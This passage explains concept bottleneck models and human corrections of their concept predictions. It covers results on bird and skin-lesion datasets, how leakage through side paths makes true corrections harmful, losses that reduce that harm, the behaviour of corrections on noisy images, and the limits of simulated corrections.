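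Vandenhirtz and colleagues found that the curves were steeper than for ordinary bottlenecks on the birds and on CIFAR-10, especially over the first few corrections. In *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues (2025) showed that a developer can add the covariances to a finished bottleneck without changing the rest of it. They summarise each curve by the area under it, which is roughly the accuracy averaged over all numbers of corrections. The table gives their results for the birds when the questions are chosen by the uncertainty rule.

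| Model | Label accuracy before corrections | Area under the curve | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 67.4% | 0.955 | 7,204 s |
| Stochastic, trained from scratch | 65.5% | 0.967 | 8,134 s |
| Covariances added afterwards | 68.4% | 0.968 | 740 s |
| The same, trained with simulated corrections | 68.2% | 0.970 | 14,084 s |

The areas are all close to 1 because accuracy is nearly perfect over most of the 112 corrections. The best model's average error is 3.0%, about a third lower than the ordinary bottleneck's 4.5%. The total area can obscure differences over the first few corrections, where the model trained from scratch did better than the one in the third row despite having a slightly smaller area.

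*Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) uses a small separate module to update the remaining concepts after each answer, and reports that people would need fewer corrections to reach a given accuracy.

The bird results probably overstate how well all these methods work. Voted concept values depend only on the species, so the concepts are strongly correlated and one answer can rule out many species at once. Where concepts vary more freely from image to image, correcting one gives less information about the others.

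### How a true correction can make the label wrong

Suppose a label is "yes" exactly when a single concept is present. The concept predictor is wrong on 10% of the images, and a side path in the model signals exactly those errors. The label predictor uses the concept score unchanged when the signal is off and reverses it when the signal is on, so the model's labels are always right.

A person now sets the concept to its correct value on every image, while the side path stays fixed. Nothing changes for the 90% of images on which the concept was already right. On the other 10%, the signal is still on, so the label predictor reverses the corrected value and gets the label wrong, where before it was right. Accuracy falls from 100% to 90%.

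The concept in this example determines the label, so harm can occur even when the concept list is complete. If the concept is present in half the images and errors are equally common in both halves, the example also meets both of Espinosa Zarlenga's conditions for benign leakage. Sufficiency holds because the side path can't add any information about the label beyond what the concept provides. Localisation holds because, once the side path is known, the concept score adds one full bit of information, as the true concept would.

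Verghese and colleagues give a general definition of such harm. Let S be the set of corrected concepts, ĉ^(S) the concept scores after those corrections, and r the side path's output, which stays fixed. The average loss is

R_S = E[L(y, f(ĉ^(S), r))],

and the intervention harm is η(S) = R_S − R_∅, where R_∅ is the loss before any corrections. Correcting S is harmful if η(S) is above zero. They call the harm partial if some concepts remain uncorrected, and full, or endpoint, harm if none do.

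Their main theorem is that the harm can be arbitrarily large even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency very nearly holds. The proof uses a concept C and an independent, unlisted property U, each present with probability 1/2. The label is the number C + bU. The concept predictor's prediction is wrong with probability p, and the side path records only whether that prediction differs from U. The label predictor recovers U by comparing the side path with the concept score.

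When the predicted concept is wrong, this comparison still gives the right U because the side path refers to the same wrong prediction, so the label is off by only 1. Correcting the concept makes the comparison give the wrong U, and the label is then off by b. With p = 1% and b = 10, correction raises the average squared error from 0.01 to 1. Yet the side path lacks only about 0.08 of the one bit of missing label information, and this gap shrinks towards zero as p does. For any p above zero, increasing b can make the harm arbitrarily large.

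The size of the harm depends entirely on b, the scale of the label. The correction doesn't change accuracy, because the same 1% of labels are wrong before and after it. The theorem therefore matters most for tasks with numerical labels, where a large mistake is worse than a small one. For a classifier judged by accuracy, the simpler example above is more worrying.

### Partial corrections

Users rarely correct every concept, and correcting only some can make a prediction worse even when correcting all of them would not. Suppose a knee's grade is the sum of its scores for bone spurs and joint space narrowing, both truly 1, and the model predicts 2 and 0. The two mistakes cancel, so the grade of 2 is right. A radiologist who corrects only the bone spur score wrongly lowers the grade to 1. Correcting both scores would bring it back to 2.

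L_int cannot prevent this because it looks only at the fully corrected state. Verghese and colleagues add a monotonic loss that looks at single steps:

L_mono = E[max(0, ℓ_{S∪{i}} − ℓ_S)],

where ℓ_S is the label loss on an image after the concepts in S have their true values, and i is one further concept. The loss is positive only when correcting i makes the prediction worse. Since there are far too many steps to check, training samples five of them for each batch of images. The monotonic loss may change the side path and the label predictor but not the concept predictor, which could otherwise learn worse concept scores just to avoid the penalty.

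They first tested it on artificial data with five listed concepts and between 2 and 15 unlisted ones. Five concepts can be corrected in 120 different orders, and they checked them all. Without either extra loss, 84% of the orders passed through a harmful state. As the label depended more on unlisted concepts, the full harm grew and more orders were harmful, but the largest partial harm did not grow. L_int made full correction beneficial on average but left partial harm. Adding the monotonic loss reduced the largest partial harm by up to 99.7%.

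For the birds, they built 80 lists of 50 concepts that differed in how much they revealed about the species. For each list, they trained three models with 32 side-path units and tested them by correcting concepts in 512 random orders. Lists that left more uncertainty about the species were again modestly associated with more harm of every kind. A one-standard-deviation increase in incompleteness was associated with increases of 0.13 standard deviations in full harm and 0.19 in the share of harmful orders. The lists also contained different concepts, so part of the association may arise because some concepts are harder to predict or annotate.

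Without the extra losses, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average log loss by 0.0198. With L_int, correcting them lowered it by 0.0019, but 91.2% of the correction orders still passed through a harmful state, and the largest partial harm averaged 0.0054. The monotonic loss lowered these figures to 51.4% and 0.0004. Label accuracy was about 78% in all three cases.

These harms are small on average. A rise of 0.0054 in log loss is equivalent to lowering the probability of the right species from 60% to 59.7%. Verghese and colleagues count an order as harmful if the loss rises by more than a hundred-millionth at any point, so the 91.2% is a poor measure of how often a user would notice. But the losses are averages over 2,374 photographs, which can hide large rises for a few of them. Some of the harm may also come from false corrections, because the "true" values were crowdworkers' records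 for individual photographs.

The effect was more noticeable on the skin lesions, where Shin and colleagues found that corrections raised the average error with sequential and joint training, whichever rule they used to choose the concepts to correct. They suspect that the 22 concepts were too few and that the label predictor had come to depend on other information hidden in the concept scores.

### Corrections on unfamiliar images

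Correcting concepts should help most when an image is too blurred or noisy for the model but still clear enough for a person. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, found that models with side paths respond worst to corrections on such images. They added noise to bird photographs and corrected every concept. An ordinary bottleneck was then equally accurate on noisy and clean photographs, because its label predictor received the same concept values for both. A concept embedding model remained much less accurate on the noisy ones.

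A correction only chooses between the concept's "present" and "absent" vectors, and the model computes both from the noisy image. In the earlier example, the "absent" vector for "hooked beak" was 1 or −1. Noise might turn it into 9, a value that never occurred in the label predictor's training, and a birdwatcher who confirms that the beak is straight would send that 9 to the label predictor. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning. They propose that a corrected model should, at a minimum, be as accurate as the best predictor that uses only the corrected values.

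Their own model, MixCEM, gives each concept a fixed vector for "present" and another for "absent", and adds an image-specific part to each:

c = c̄ + (1 − H(p̂)) r(x).

Here c̄ is the fixed vector, r(x) is the part computed from the image, and H(p̂) is the entropy of the concept's predicted probability in bits. The image-specific part vanishes at a probability of 0.5, where the entropy is 1, but 92% of it remains at 0.99, where the entropy is about 0.08. The design relies on noisy images making the concept predictions less certain, as they did for the bird images. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report that the design improved accuracy after corrections on both familiar and unfamiliar images. But if a model is confidently wrong about an unfamiliar image, the formula leaves the image-specific part almost intact.

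Ordinary bottlenecks are safe from noise only because noise does not change how the concepts relate to the label. They are not protected when new images show something the concept list does not cover, such as the unfamiliar feet of Skirzyński and colleagues' robots.

### What simulated corrections leave out

The curves in these studies come from programs that copy recorded values, so the corrections always match the answer key. People make mistakes, and whether their answers help depends on how accurate the model already is. On the bird images, a typical concept predictor matches the voted values more often than the crowdworkers did. If a person as accurate as the crowdworkers answered 100 randomly chosen questions, about 18 of her answers would differ from the voted values, compared with about 5 of the model's. She would usually improve the scores if she answered only questions where the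 model's predicted probability is close to 50%. This is a second advantage of asking about uncertain concepts, and the simulated curves do not show it.

When a model uses a person's correction of one concept to update others, mistaken corrections spread too. A mistaken "yes" to "mainly yellow" would raise the predicted probability of "yellow crown" from 38% to 83%, just as a correct one would. Vandenhirtz and colleagues acknowledge that people's answers are not always correct and leave the problem to later research.

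When a bird's wings are out of sight, a common practice is to record every wing colour as absent. Shin and colleagues tested this practice on photographs for which the model had predicted every concept correctly. Corrections should have had no effect, but the label error rose to more than seven times its original level. A black tern has black wings whether or not they are visible, and entering "no" for black wings pushed the model towards other species. The interface should let people skip a concept they cannot judge and keep the model's prediction for it.

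A truthful answer can also conflict with the voted values. Most photographs of black terns show black underparts, but a few show white ones. Shin and colleagues found that a model trained on voted values could identify the species of these few birds correctly when it wrongly predicted black underparts, but could get the species wrong when it used the true colour. They warn that the same could happen to people who look different from most of their group.

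People correcting concepts may also want to answer "probably". *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (2023) found that models trained without uncertain answers handle them poorly, even when they predict the concepts accurately. Someone also has to decide what probability "probably" stands for. If there are several possible wing colours, "probably red" does not show how to divide the remaining probability among the others.

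Time also limits the number of corrections. At 0.7 seconds per concept, the 12 corrections that halved the error on birds would take about 8 seconds, and all 112 would take about 78 seconds. These timings come from crowdworkers who annotated birds in groups of related concepts. A radiologist judging bone spurs would probably need longer per concept, and she might be able to grade the knee herself in the time it takes to correct a few scores.

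Experiments with real people suggest how far the simulations are from practice. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' study, participants overlooked more than a quarter of the concepts present, even with only 8 to check. However, they were predicting a finished classifier's output rather than correcting a bottleneck. A developer could measure the effect of correction directly by having the intended users correct the model on a few hundred images, then comparing their labels and the time they took with those of users who label the same images without the model.
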